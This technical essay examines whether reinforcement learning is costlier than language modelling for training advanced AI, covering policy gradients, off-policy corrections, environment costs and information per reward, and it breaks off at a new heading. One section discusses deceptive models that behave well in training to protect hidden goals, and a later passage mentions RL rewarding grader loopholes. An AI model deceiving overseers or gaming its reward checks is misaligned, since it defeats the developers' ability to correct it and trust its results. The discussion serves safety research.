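# Training competitiveness of reinforcement learning versus language modelling for producing advanced AI

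## The two training methods and the argument about their cost

Language modelling and reinforcement learning (RL) are the two main methods for training advanced AI systems. In language modelling, a neural network learns to predict the next piece of an existing text. In RL, the network acts, receives a score for the result, and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The methods differ in cost, which matters for AI safety because some researchers expect a system that only predicts to be easier to keep safe than one that learned to pursue results.

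Evan Hubinger (2020) made the argument about cost in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, which he wrote as a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of AI. He suggested that large-scale RL could be a far more expensive route to advanced AI than language modelling because of how the two methods work.

### Predicting the next token

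A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training compares these probabilities with the token that does come next, and the penalty for a poor prediction is the cross-entropy loss:

L(θ) = − Σₜ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ)

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and xₜ is token number t of the text. The loss is the negative of the sum, over every position in the text, of the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A position adds nothing to the loss if the model gave that token a probability of 1, 0.69 if it gave one half, and 4.6 if it gave one in a hundred. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) has the same objective without the minus sign, as a quantity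 to maximise. An optimiser then computes the gradient, which is the direction in which a small change to all the parameters alters the loss fastest, adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this over trillions of tokens.

Nobody has to label the data, since the text contains the right answer at every position. Developers can also collect the text before training and reuse it for the next model. They call this first, general round of training pretraining and the resulting model a base model.

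### Learning from reward

In RL the network is a policy: a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. University of Washington lecture slides translate this for language models. The situation is the text so far, an action is one more token, and an episode is a full answer. One complete attempt at a task, from prompt to final result, is a rollout. A reward function gives the rollout a number, for instance 1 if a program passes its tests and 0 if it fails. The simplest rule for learning from that number, called REINFORCE or the basic policy gradient, is:

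∇J(θ) = E( R(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x; θ) )

J is the average reward, and ∇J is the direction of change in the parameters that raises it fastest. On the right, π(y | x; θ) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, so ∇ log π is the direction that makes that answer more likely. R is the answer's reward, and E is the average over many prompts and answers. The method samples answers from the model, pushes the model towards each answer in proportion to its reward, and averages the pushes.

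Developers usually subtract a baseline from the reward, such as the average reward for the same prompt. Suppose a model tries a mathematics problem eight times and succeeds twice, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The average reward is 0.25, so each success counts for 0.75 and each failure for −0.25. The update makes the two correct answers more likely and the six incorrect ones less likely.

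The two formulas are similar. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, which is the quantity inside the cross-entropy loss. RL differs in two ways. The model being trained has to write the text itself, because the average is taken over its own answers, and a single number, R, weights the whole answer, whereas prediction has a separate target at every token. Data produced by the current version of the model are called on-policy, and the model has to keep generating them because each update leaves the earlier rollouts slightly out of date. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes this cycle for chatbots. The policy generates completions, a reward model (a second network that stands in for human judges) scores them, and the optimiser updates the policy.

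### How developers combine them

Current systems go through both kinds of training in sequence. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents a recent case. The team pretrained its largest model, with 375 billion parameters, on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific literature, and this stage took most of the computing power. The next stage was mid-training, which continued next-token prediction on about 1.9 trillion tokens of selected data, richer in long documents, reasoning, code and records of AI agents at work. (The term has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses it for any phase between pretraining and the final stages, typically shorter than pretraining and longer than the final stages.) The team then applied RL, training five separate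 copies for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction following. Each copy acted in an environment such as a sandboxed computer or a simulated user, and an automatic verifier scored the outcome. The team merged the five copies into one model and finished with supervised fine-tuning, which is next-token training on demonstrations. Other developers follow a similar order. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) reports that Qwen3-Coder-Next, GLM-5 and Composer 2 all had a mid-training stage of hundreds of billions of tokens.

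### Two kinds of competitiveness

Hubinger wanted to compare proposals for building safe AI, but he did not think safety alone was enough to judge them by. He pointed out that doing nothing is perfectly safe but leaves the world as exposed to other people's AI as before. A useful proposal also has to be competitive, a requirement he split into two parts.

Training competitiveness is whether a team, or a group of teams, with a reasonable lead could use a training procedure without losing that lead entirely. In the Future of Life Institute's July 2020 podcast episode *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment*, Hubinger counted time, effort, energy, compute and data among the requirements of training. Performance competitiveness is whether the finished system could do the jobs for which people want advanced AI.

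Neither definition sets a numerical threshold. A team with a year's lead can use procedures that would make a team with a month's lead fall behind, so the same procedure may count as competitive in one race but not in another.

Hubinger's discussion of "microscope AI", an idea of the researcher Chris Olah, shows that an approach can do well on the training test and still fail the performance test for some kinds of work. A developer trains a purely predictive model on some body of data, uses transparency tools to find out what the model has learned, and gives that knowledge to human decision-makers. Training looked promising because developers already knew how to build strong predictors, and Hubinger cited GPT-2, though he left open how much it would cost to extract the knowledge. He called performance the "sticky point". Better-informed people might be enough for a few large decisions of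 the kind a chief executive makes, but not for running a factory that needs very fast responses, or for the many small decisions where hiring a person costs too much.

### The argument of 2020

The cost argument belongs to the first of Hubinger's eleven proposals, which he called "Reinforcement learning + transparency tools". The idea was to train agents in a rich environment with many participants, where honesty, cooperation and willingness to accept correction pay off, much as evolution made humans fairly cooperative. People would then inspect the result for signs of deception. As an existing example of such an environment he pointed to OpenAI's game of hide and seek, in which simulated agents learn by playing against each other. When he came to the cost of training, he compared the plan with simple language modelling:

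1. On-policy data are hard to collect. The agent has to produce them by acting, in an environment that is complex, difficult to simulate and perhaps partly the real world.
2. RL has low sample efficiency, meaning that the agent improves little for each attempt it makes.
3. Full-scale RL could therefore be much less training-competitive than language modelling.

The cost of RL training is roughly the number of rollouts times the cost of one rollout. Low sample efficiency increases the number of rollouts, and a demanding environment makes each one more expensive. A simulated board game may take millions of attempts, but each one costs almost nothing. Hubinger's other remarks from that year fit this reading. In the podcast, he was fairly hopeful about the training cost of AI safety via debate, a scheme in which two models argue opposite sides before a human judge, because it resembles the self-play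 that had worked so well for AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system. He expected trouble collecting enough data for debate too, but he was not dismissing RL in general. He also said that the features that make an environment safe to learn in could make it harder to simulate, which would make the problem worse for his own first proposal.

Hubinger gave no figures for either premise and presented the conclusion as a possibility. Elsewhere in the paper, he raised a point against the second premise. People generally find it easier to judge behaviour than to produce it, so human approval might be a richer training signal than comparison with human examples. He did not think this was necessarily so, since a strong language model might also supply a rich signal for imitation.

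The argument depends on two provisos as much as on its premises. If RL is necessary to do anything powerful, and language modelling is insufficient, it doesn't matter which is easier. Hubinger thought the need for RL would depend on whether developers must explicitly train agents, which he called "very much an open question".

The other proviso is that RL may not be the only source of agency (the ability to pursue a goal over many steps, choosing actions for their effects and adjusting to what happens), even if advanced AI needs it. A developer might get agency by training a model to imitate an actor that already has it, such as a human. A network that learns to reproduce what a skilled person does at each stage of a long task could learn the planning as well as the actions. Hubinger guessed that imitating human language, with some help on sample efficiency, would be competitive for highly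 cognitive tasks like general decision-making but not for fine motor control.

The difference in cost is therefore a reason to choose the cheaper method only where prediction, including the prediction of agents, can lead to the same abilities as RL. Developers who want abilities that prediction cannot produce will have to pay for RL or go without them.

### What counts as full-scale RL

Hubinger did not define "full-scale RL". The term could mean training a network from random parameters using only reward, as with agents in games like hide and seek, or it could mean applying a great deal of RL to a pretrained language model.

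The verdict depends heavily on whether RL starts from a random network or a pretrained model. Both premises apply fully to a random network. K2-Horizon's largest model has a vocabulary of about 250,000 tokens, and a network that picked among them at random would produce one particular ten-token answer about once in 10⁵⁴ attempts. Without successes there is no reward to learn from, so RL on language tasks would hardly get started. A pretrained model already writes plausible answers, so some of its attempts succeed from the beginning. Pretraining has then supplied most of the general ability, and the two methods share one budget instead of competing. The open question is how much further ability each additional unit of RL adds.

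We can therefore learn little about one reading from evidence about the other. The success of RL on top of language models does not refute a claim about RL from scratch. Even if RL from scratch is hopeless, RL may still be a good investment for someone who already owns a good base model.

The term "full-scale" stays useful if it is reserved for RL that takes place in a rich environment and has to supply most of a system's abilities, whatever the starting point. *K2-Horizon* does not meet that standard, since the team credits pretraining with most of the model's knowledge and general language ability, and describes the later stages as sharpening the model in selected domains. The boundary is not sharp, though, and a developer who keeps adding RL to a pretrained model may at some point cross it without changing anything else about the method.

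### Why safety researchers asked

Microscope AI is one of several safety proposals that depend on predictive models. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) presents the most developed of these. It suggests treating a pretrained language model as a predictor of what the world's text would contain, and conditioning it by giving it an opening that implies some favourable situation, so that the most likely continuation is useful human work. The recurring example of such work is a research paper on AI alignment that a capable human might have written.

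Hubinger and colleagues expected such a model to present the easiest inner alignment problem they knew of. Inner alignment is the problem of getting a model to pursue the objective it is trained on, rather than another objective that produces the same behaviour during training. The main worry is a deceptive model, which performs well in training only to protect a goal of its own. They thought prediction was less prone to this for several reasons. Once a network knows a lot about the world, "predict the next token" takes very little extra to specify, whereas "satisfy human preferences" takes a great deal, and when the intended goal is simple, fewer unintended goals are simpler still. The prediction objective also gives no direct reward for sacrificing accuracy now to gain something later. And a network needs little understanding of its own situation to predict text well. They did not regard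 these reasons as a guarantee, because a model needs the machinery for long-term planning to predict humans, and RL fine-tuning might lead the model to use that machinery for its own goals.

A safe predictor helps little if everyone else builds something stronger for the same money, so the paper also makes a case for competitiveness. Hubinger and colleagues renamed training competitiveness "implementation competitiveness" and changed the test slightly, so that a proposal fails if it is significantly harder to carry out than the alternatives, for example in compute or data. Their argument had three premises. The most capable models of the day were large language models, which seemed to be well described as predictors. The vast majority of their compute went into pretraining. Finally, they guessed that fine-tuning mostly targets existing abilities and adds few new ones.

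The cost then depends on what fine-tuning does to the predictor. It may merely select one of the many situations the predictor can already model, leaving it a predictor. In that case, careful conditioning would be a variation on what leading developers do anyway, with some overhead for choosing safe conditions. Alternatively, fine-tuning may turn the predictor into something else, such as an agent that seeks reward. Developers who wanted to keep the safety benefits would then have to stop fine-tuning or change it substantially, which could make the proposal expensive. The authors considered the first possibility plausible but uncertain for RL from human feedback, the standard fine-tuning method at the time. They added in a footnote that "all bets are off" if a new paradigm displaced pretraining plus fine-tuning. They also accepted that performance would be limited, since a model that only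 predicts humans cannot go beyond what some conceivable humans could do.

The premise about compute describes how developers divided their compute in 2023, and they can divide it differently whenever that gives better results. The premise still held for the K2 Team's pipeline in November 2026. Even where it holds, it only modestly supports the premise about abilities, because a stage that uses a small share of the compute could still add something important. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University considered it unclear whether the later stages extend a model's reasoning beyond what pretraining gave it, so they built a controlled set-up to separate the stages' contributions (*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, 2025). With total compute held fixed, mid-training followed by RL beat RL alone by 10.8% on hard problems unlike those in training.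 So at least some of the apparent gain from RL depends on earlier next-token training.

Others doubted that developers would use predictors just because they were cheap to train. Rubi Hudson, a co-author of the 2023 paper, defended the approach in *The Case for Predictive Models* (2024), but he observed that a little scaffolding turns a strong predictor into an agent. The first laboratory to have such a predictor could therefore easily build an agent, and he thought the largest risk was perhaps that it would choose to do so. A sceptic in the comments thought it quite unlikely that conditions humans can understand would get as much performance out of a model as RL and supervised fine-tuning do, an objection that low training costs do not address.

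In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Hubinger, by then at Anthropic, said he believed the safety half of the 2023 case had held up well, and he lowered his estimate of the chance that pretraining alone produces catastrophic misalignment from 5–10% to 1–5%. He now worried most about RL on tasks that involve influencing the world over long periods, which in early 2024 he had given a 20–25% chance of leading to catastrophe. He thought that relatively small amounts of RL bring out a persona the base model already contains, but that enough RL on long tasks would create a coherent agent with its own goals. He thought developers were still mostly using small amounts. How long that lasts depends in part on the economics, because developers have more commercial reason to continue if further RL adds a lot of ability for its cost.

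## The cost of collecting on-policy data

Hubinger's first premise was that on-policy data are hard to collect. For a language model working on text problems, collecting them mostly means running the model, which developers already do for their customers. The added difficulty is that the rollouts must come from a recent version of the model, and someone has to build the environment and provide a trusted checker.

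### Why the data have to be fresh

The policy gradient is an average over the answers the current model would give. *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Language Models* (Huang, Li et al., 2025) notes that the formula is exact when the answers come from the current model. A trainer that reuses answers from an older version of the model averages over the wrong distribution.

Suppose the old version of the model solved a type of problem by trial and error 90% of the time and by algebra 10% of the time, and the current version uses each method half the time. A batch of ten old answers would typically contain one algebraic answer, so most of the update would be based on trial and error, which the model is already using less. If the old version never used algebra, the batch would contain no evidence about whether algebra works.

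Importance sampling corrects for the mismatch. The trainer multiplies each answer's push by a ratio:

w = π(y | x) / μ(y | x)

Here π is the current policy and μ is the older policy that wrote the answer. In the example, an algebraic answer gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5 and a trial-and-error answer gets 0.5/0.9 = 0.56. On average, the weighted batch gives the same update as the current model's own answers would.

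The correction makes the update noisier, because it depends heavily on the few answers with large weights. *PipelineRL* (Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2025) measures this effect with the effective sample size, (Σw)² / (N Σw²), where N is the number of answers. It equals 1 for perfectly fresh data and 0.36 for the batch of ten, so those ten old answers are worth fewer than four new ones.

Long answers make the problem worse, since an answer's ratio is the product of its tokens' ratios. If the new model gives each of 1,000 tokens a probability just 1% higher than the old one did, the ratio for the whole answer is about 21,000. Trainers therefore usually cap the ratios (Piché and colleagues used a cap of 5) or apply them token by token, which makes the average slightly wrong but the updates steadier.

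Pretraining avoids all this, because the same text suits every model equally well. Last year's rollouts, by contrast, are off-policy for this year's model. They still have some value. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that developers feed records of old runs into later stages such as mid-training. The model then learns to imitate these records as text.

### One step of training

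A step of RL begins with a batch of prompts, typically 48 in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025). One set of chips, the generators, writes 16 answers to each prompt, which makes 768 rollouts. A checker then scores them. For a programming task, it runs the code in a sandbox, an isolated computer where mistakes do no harm. Another set of chips, the trainer, compares each score with the average for the same prompt, computes the gradient and updates the parameters. The trainer then sends the new parameters to the generators, and the next step begins.

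In *RLAX*, Apple's account of its own RL system, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out that if the chips that generate rollouts and the chips that train the model take strict turns, one set is always idle. The generators also have to wait for their slowest rollout. In *RL Systems Mind the Gap*, Chen, Cheang and Patel (2026) trained open models as coding agents and recorded one rollout that took 7,500 seconds, or just over two hours.

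Generation also uses chips less efficiently than training on existing text. When a network trains on a text, it can process all the positions in parallel because every token is already there. When it generates text, it has to finish each token before it starts the next, and the chip must fetch the model's parameters from memory again for each one. The chip designer Reiner Pope explained to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that arithmetic speed therefore limits how fast a model can process existing text, while memory speed limits how fast it can generate new text.

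Developers generate many answers at once so that the chip can use each fetch of the model's weights for all of them. Piché and colleagues found that on a single GPU running a model with 7 billion parameters, output grew almost in proportion to the number of simultaneous answers, up to 128. This dependence on large batches makes RL harder to speed up with more hardware. If a developer spreads the same 768 rollouts over twice as many chips, each chip has half as many to generate and runs less efficiently.

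### What an on-policy token costs

Counting only operations, an on-policy token takes about a third more compute than a pretraining token. If the model uses N parameters for each token, running it on one token takes about 2N operations, a multiplication and an addition for each parameter, and computing the gradient takes about 4N more. Pretraining therefore takes about 6N operations per token. RL has to generate the token first, which adds another 2N. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) gives the same total of 8N, or 10N if a frozen reference copy of the model also evaluates each token.

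The larger difference comes from idle hardware. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, written for the research group Epoch AI, assumed that pretraining achieves 15–35% of the chips' peak speed and RL 5–20%. The middle values are about 23% and 10% (geometric means, since they treat the ranges as log-normal). The cost ratio is then:

(8N / 0.10) ÷ (6N / 0.23) ≈ 3

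An appendix to the same article gives a lower range for RL, 1–10%, which raises the ratio to about 10. Even the most unfavourable pairing, RL at 1% and pretraining at 35%, gives a ratio of only 47.

Those efficiencies are assumptions, but other evidence points to similar ratios. Pope guessed that generation is about 30% as efficient as training, and said this might be generous. If that figure is applied only to the 2N of generation, an on-policy token takes about twice as much chip time as a pretraining token. Chen and colleagues measured a real run in which 64 chips trained at 10.5% of their peak speed while 192 others generated. Averaged over all 256 chips, that is 2.6% of peak, compared with 23% for pretraining, so each token the trainer used took about nine times as much chip time as a pretraining token.

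That last figure is higher partly because it includes waste. Chen and colleagues started more rollouts than they needed, to avoid waiting for the slowest, and threw away 60% of them. Trainers also commonly drop any group in which all the answers got the same score, because the model learns nothing when no answer is better than average. *Divergent Paths* (2026) describes agent training that dropped such groups, in which generation took 89% of all operations and training took 11%. Each token that reached the trainer therefore took about nine times as many operations as a pretraining token. If all that generation ran at Pope's 30%, the ratio in chip time would be 28. This is probably too high, because the count includes text that the agent only read, which chips process efficiently.

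An on-policy token takes between two and thirty times as much compute as a pretraining token, depending on how much data the developer discards. That is a real handicap, but a developer who needs a hundredth as many tokens for RL as for pretraining would still use less compute on RL. Compute alone would make RL prohibitive only if it required a very large number of tokens, which depends on how little the model learns from each reward.

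### Training on slightly old data

Running the generators and the trainer at the same time removes much of the idle time, but the trainer must then accept data that are a few updates old. Piché and colleagues describe this trade-off by expressing learning speed as the improvement per sample times the number of samples per second. Fresh data maximise the improvement per sample, while keeping the generators and trainer constantly busy maximises the number of samples per second.

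The usual compromise is to generate one large batch, split it into portions and make one update with each. The last portion is the most out of date. When Piché and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics this way, training worked with 32 updates per batch but diverged with 64.

PipelineRL never stops to wait for a batch to finish. After every update, the generators pause briefly, load the new parameters and continue their half-written answers, so the end of a long answer comes from a newer version of the model than the beginning. On 128 GPUs, PipelineRL reached the same rewards about twice as fast as the conventional method with 32 updates per batch. Its oldest tokens were further out of date than any in the conventional runs, but most of its data were nearly up to date, and its effective sample size stayed close to that of a conventional run with eight updates per batch.

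Khatri and colleagues tested PipelineRL in a study that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. It reached roughly the same final pass rate as the conventional method with less computation, and it worked best when the trainer could get no more than eight steps ahead of the generators. Chen and colleagues set a limit of 16 steps in two of their runs, and Apple's usual setting accepts rollouts up to 32 steps old. The best limit probably depends on how far each update moves the model.

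Huang and colleagues also saved time without using old data. They generated a large batch of answers at once, which uses the generators efficiently, then fed it to the trainer in small portions and added up the gradients before making a single update. They also skipped answers that scored close to their group's average. Together, these changes cut training time by 83% compared with a standard implementation, though only on models with up to 3 billion parameters.

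Even data from the current version of the model can be slightly off-policy. The generators and the trainer run different software that adds numbers in different orders, so rounding gives the same token slightly different probabilities. Zhou and colleagues saw importance ratios that differed from 1 even when the generators and the trainer had identical parameters. The effect on training can be large. When Khatri and colleagues computed the model's final layer at higher precision in both, the asymptotic pass rate (the level their fitted curve approaches as compute grows) rose from 0.52 to 0.61.

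They measured that gain on their baseline method. In their final recipe, which used a different loss function and several other improvements, the same fix made little difference to an 8-billion-parameter model, although it still helped a larger one. The mismatch seems to harm fragile methods most, and it is easy to fix once a team knows about it.

Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, argue that training does not need to be on-policy in the first place. Their method, OAPL, starts from a goal with two parts: earn a high reward, and stay close to the policy that generated the data. The best policy for that goal satisfies a simple equation:

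β log( π(y | x) / μ(y | x) ) = R(x, y) − V(x)

The method estimates V, a baseline for each prompt, from the group's rewards, and β sets how strongly the model must stay close to μ. The trainer adjusts π until the two sides of the equation match as closely as possible on the available answers. The equation holds for every answer, whichever policy wrote it, so the method needs no importance weights and avoids the noise they add.

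In programming tasks, the generators could fall about 400 updates behind. The resulting model matched DeepCoder, a public model trained with a conventional method, while using about a third as many generated answers. This considerably weakens Hubinger's premise for such tasks. But rollouts are still less reusable than text, because they come from an earlier stage of the same training run and OAPL deletes its stored answers whenever the generators receive new parameters.

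Better scheduling has not removed all the waste. In Chen and colleagues' four experiments, published in June 2026, the trainer spent between 30% and 74% of its time waiting. The worst case was mainly due to easy tasks rather than stale data. On average, the model solved 55% of the problems at every attempt, so it learned nothing from them. Another run saved unfinished rollouts and resumed them later, after the model had changed. The newer model then had to work in a sandbox full of files that the older model had half edited, which Chen and colleagues suspected contributed to its low success rate.

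### Environments and checkers

The calculation so far leaves out the cost of the tasks. Pretraining began with text people had already written for other reasons, whereas developers have to build most RL tasks. Barber and Denain, also writing for Epoch AI, interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and at the start-ups that supply them. A task (an instruction and a way of grading the result) usually cost $200 to $2,000. A replica of a website cost about $20,000, and one interviewee estimated around $300,000 for a good copy of a complex product such as the messaging service Slack. Exclusive rights multiplied the price by four or five.

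Programming tasks are cheaper to create because software projects keep records of past fixes. Kourabi and Patel describe an automated process that starts with 450,000 proposed code changes from GitHub. It keeps a change only if at least one test fails beforehand and the change makes all the failing tests pass without breaking others. After some further filters, 21,336 usable tasks remain, about one in twenty of the original changes.

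Graders are harder to get right than they look because RL strengthens whatever earns the reward, including tricks such as finding the repaired code in a later version of the project. Barber and Denain's interviewees said closing such loopholes takes many rounds of checking. Well-known tasks can be faulty too. According to Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article on companies that sell training data, OpenAI stopped using the programming test SWE-bench Verified after a check of 138 of its tasks found substantive problems in 59.4% of them.

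There is no reliable total for what the industry spends on environments. In September 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year. Most 2026 figures cover a broader category. The six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data companies, according to a Forbes estimate relayed in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*. That article found no separate figure for environments. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026) reported that Mercor, which recruits experts to produce and grade training data, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from developers of foundation models.

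These are large sums, but computing costs far more. OpenAI planned to spend $32 billion on training models in 2026, according to The Decoder. Buying $1 billion worth of environments would add about 3% to a budget of that size. The company could also reuse environments, such as website replicas, to train later models. Rollouts go out of date quickly, but environments can last for years, at least until the tasks become too easy for the models.

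Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* puts the length of a typical attempt at a frontier task at about 100,000 tokens. At the $15 per million tokens that one developer charged its customers, an attempt costs $1.50. Mechanize expected the total for all the attempts at one task to reach a few thousand dollars within a year, more than most tasks cost to buy. The company sells environments, so it has an interest in persuading developers to pay for better ones, but its argument is reasonable because a faulty $200 task can waste $2,000 of computation.

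Management may constrain developers more than money does. Barber and Denain's interviewees said that experts were fairly easy to find, and that the main bottleneck was maintaining quality while producing many more tasks. A developer that has already learned to do this may have an advantage that a richer competitor can't buy quickly.

### When the world sets the pace

A developer can run thousands of copies of a software environment at once, but this helps less when each attempt takes a long time. Extra copies do not make any single attempt finish sooner, and the model cannot learn from an attempt until the attempt has a result.

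If a task takes a full day, a training run of 1,000 updates, the length Piché and colleagues used, would take 1,000 days with perfectly fresh data. If the data can be eight updates old, the trainer can make eight updates in the time one attempt takes, and the run falls to 125 days. With a lag of 400 updates it would take two and a half days, but Ritter and colleagues reported a lag of that size for programming problems, and it may not work for day-long projects. These delays matter more for training competitiveness than the price of tokens does, because a lead is measured in time and buying more chips doesn't make a day-long attempt finish sooner.

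Physical robots have the same problem, and each parallel attempt also needs another machine. A batch of 768 one-minute attempts would take one robot nearly 13 hours. A hundred robots could supply 1,000 such batches in a little over five days if nothing broke and nobody had to put the objects back in place. Reusing old data is therefore more valuable in robotics, and Ritter and colleagues note that off-policy algorithms often learn more efficiently than on-policy ones on standard robot-control tests. Hubinger's premise is strongest here, as he recognised when he singled out fine motor control as a poor fit for imitating language.

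A company with a popular product gets some real-world data almost for free, because its users constantly give tasks to a recent version of its model. Kourabi and Patel credit such data with allowing Cursor and Windsurf, which make programming tools, to train competitive models without a large laboratory's resources. But when the model experiments and fails, paying customers get the bad results. A user also normally asks for something once and will not sit through sixteen attempts, so the trainer cannot compare a group of attempts from the same starting point.

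Companies without users can buy recordings of other companies' users. Huxiu reports prices of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan for one record of a user's behaviour and about 10,000 yuan for a complete piece of work. At Mechanize's $1.50 per rollout, a developer could generate roughly a hundred rollouts for the price of the cheapest recording. The recording is also off-policy, so it is more useful as an example to imitate than as data for a policy gradient. However, it may show a person succeeding at something the model fails to do in all hundred rollouts.

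## How much a model learns from each sample

Hubinger's second premise was that RL has low sample efficiency. Since 2025, people have mostly argued about this in terms of how much information each sample provides. A pass-or-fail reward provides at most one bit, however long the attempt, whereas a model can learn from every token of text. This is correct, but it doesn't determine how much RL training costs, because the amount a model improves per bit can vary.

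### Samples, computation and bits

Sample efficiency is improvement per example or per rollout. Compute efficiency is improvement per unit of computation. Information efficiency is the number of bits that training supplies per unit of computation, whether or not the model uses them.

Suppose two methods both raise a model's pass rate (the share of its attempts that succeed) from 20% to 60%. Method A takes 10,000 rollouts of 1,000 tokens each, and method B takes 1,000 rollouts of 50,000 tokens each. B is ten times as sample-efficient but only a fifth as compute-efficient, because it uses 50 million tokens and A uses 10 million. If every rollout yields one bit, B also gets a fiftieth as many bits per token as A, which exaggerates its disadvantage, since it needs only five times as many tokens for the same improvement.

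Hubinger's premise is about sample efficiency and the information argument is about bits, but training competitiveness depends on compute efficiency. Anyone who uses bits to estimate how much compute training needs therefore has to assume that a bit improves a model about as much in pretraining as in RL.

### Revealed answers and pass-or-fail rewards

The more surprising an event is, the more information it conveys. If a model assigned probability p to an event, finding out that it happened conveys −log₂ p bits, which is one bit for the result of a fair coin toss and three bits for an event with a one-in-eight chance.

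Take a model that has to complete a sentence with one token and gives the right token a probability of p. In pretraining the text reveals the right token, which conveys −log₂ p bits. In RL the model picks a token and finds out only whether it was right. A success has probability p and conveys −log₂ p bits, and a failure has probability 1 − p and conveys −log₂(1 − p) bits. The average is:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

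| Pass rate p | Revealed answer, −log₂ p | Pass-or-fail reward, H(p) | Attempts that carry as much as one revealed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100,000 | 16.6 bits | 0.00018 bits | 92,000 |
| 1/100 | 6.6 bits | 0.081 bits | 82 |
| 1/2 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 |
| 9/10 | 0.15 bits | 0.47 bits | 0.3 |

An untrained network with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens fails in nearly all its attempts to guess the right token, and each failure rules out only one of the 100,000.

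It may seem odd that a single bit can direct an update to billions of parameters. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 study led by John Schulman, gives a short proof that the size of the update makes no difference. A policy-gradient update G is a direction S, which makes the sampled answer more likely, multiplied by the advantage A, which is the reward minus the baseline. The model's own parameters and the sampled answer fix S, so S would be the same whatever the reward function was. Only A depends on the reward function R, and therefore:

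I(G; R | history) ≤ H(A)

The left side is the information the update contains about the reward function, given everything that happened earlier in training. It cannot exceed the entropy of one number. The bound applies to policy gradients, not to RL in general. An algorithm that also learned to predict what its environment does next could extract much more information from the same attempt.

*sft v rl* (2025), a blog post that works through similar proofs, points out that the developer needs a source for the revealed answers. If people have already written an answer down, the model gets −log₂ p bits from one sample. If the developer has to sample from the model until it succeeds, that takes about 1/p attempts. At a pass rate of 1/100, the 6.6 bits are then spread over 100 attempts, or 0.066 bits each, which is no better than the 0.081 bits of a pass-or-fail reward. So the advantage in the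 table depends on having a stock of correct answers, and next-token training lacks it on problems that nobody has solved.

How bad RL looks on a graph also depends on the scale of the pass-rate axis. The reward carries at least half a bit when the pass rate is between 0.11 and 0.89, which is 78% of an ordinary axis from 0 to 1. On a logarithmic axis from 1/100,000 to 1, where each tenfold increase takes up the same width, that range covers only 18% of the axis, at the far right.

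The case for the logarithmic axis is that an untrained model has to raise its pass rate from 1/100,000 to 1/10,000 and so on, and each tenfold step might take about the same amount of compute. This is an assumption, since the known scaling laws for pretraining relate compute to prediction loss, not to pass rates. If each tenfold cut in the error rate required the same compute instead, the whole climb from 0 to 90% would be a single step, and rewards would be least informative at high pass rates, where a developer is trying to get from 99% to 99.9%.

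### Why rewards teach most at a pass rate of one half

A pass-or-fail result is hardest to predict when success and failure are equally likely, so H(p) peaks at p = 1/2. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Pass-Rate Control*, show that three other quantities peak there too. One is the chance that a group of attempts contains both a success and a failure, without which the comparison with the group's average gives no update:

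S(p) = 1 − pᴺ − (1 − p)ᴺ

For groups of N = 8 attempts, this chance is 99% at a pass rate of one half, 57% at one tenth and 8% at one hundredth. The second quantity is the number of success–failure pairs in a group, which is 16 when four of the eight attempts succeed and 7 when one does. The third is the sum of the squared advantages, which is proportional to the number of pairs. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reaches the same conclusion from the variance of the reward, p(1 − p), and *SPEED-RL* (2025) reaches it from the gradient's signal-to-noise ratio.

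Zhu, Zhang and their co-workers at Baidu used this to speed up the training of coding agents. When only one or two of eight attempts at a task succeeded, they restarted the model partway through a successful attempt. When six or seven succeeded, they restarted it partway through a failed one. Both changes pushed the pass rate towards one half, and the model learned only from the steps it took after the restart. A model with 14 billion parameters matched the best score of ordinary training in 66 hours instead of 133, and one with 32 billion did so in 173 hours instead of 268. The number of bits in the reward therefore affects training speed in practice, at least when the tasks and the method stay the same.

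Attempts at a single task also differ in how useful they are. In *Speeding up RL with high-leverage samples*, Goel and Li (2026) note that the average gradient is ∇p/p from a success and −∇p/(1 − p) from a failure, where p is the pass rate. At a pass rate of one tenth, a success gives nine times as strong a signal as a failure. They assume that the noise is the same for both, so matching the signal-to-noise ratio of one success takes 9² = 81 failures, because averaging m samples improves that ratio only by √m.

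This is consistent with the rule about one half, because Goel and Li's measure averages 1 for every task and so can rank attempts only within a task. They discarded the less useful attempts and used the time saved to generate more. In tests with an 8-billion-parameter model and 2,048 mathematics problems, every run that did this scored at least as well as ordinary training in the same time. With this method, the model learns a little less per rollout but more per hour. The test was small, though, and came from Applied Compute, a company that trains models for its customers.

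### Longer tasks, fewer bits per token

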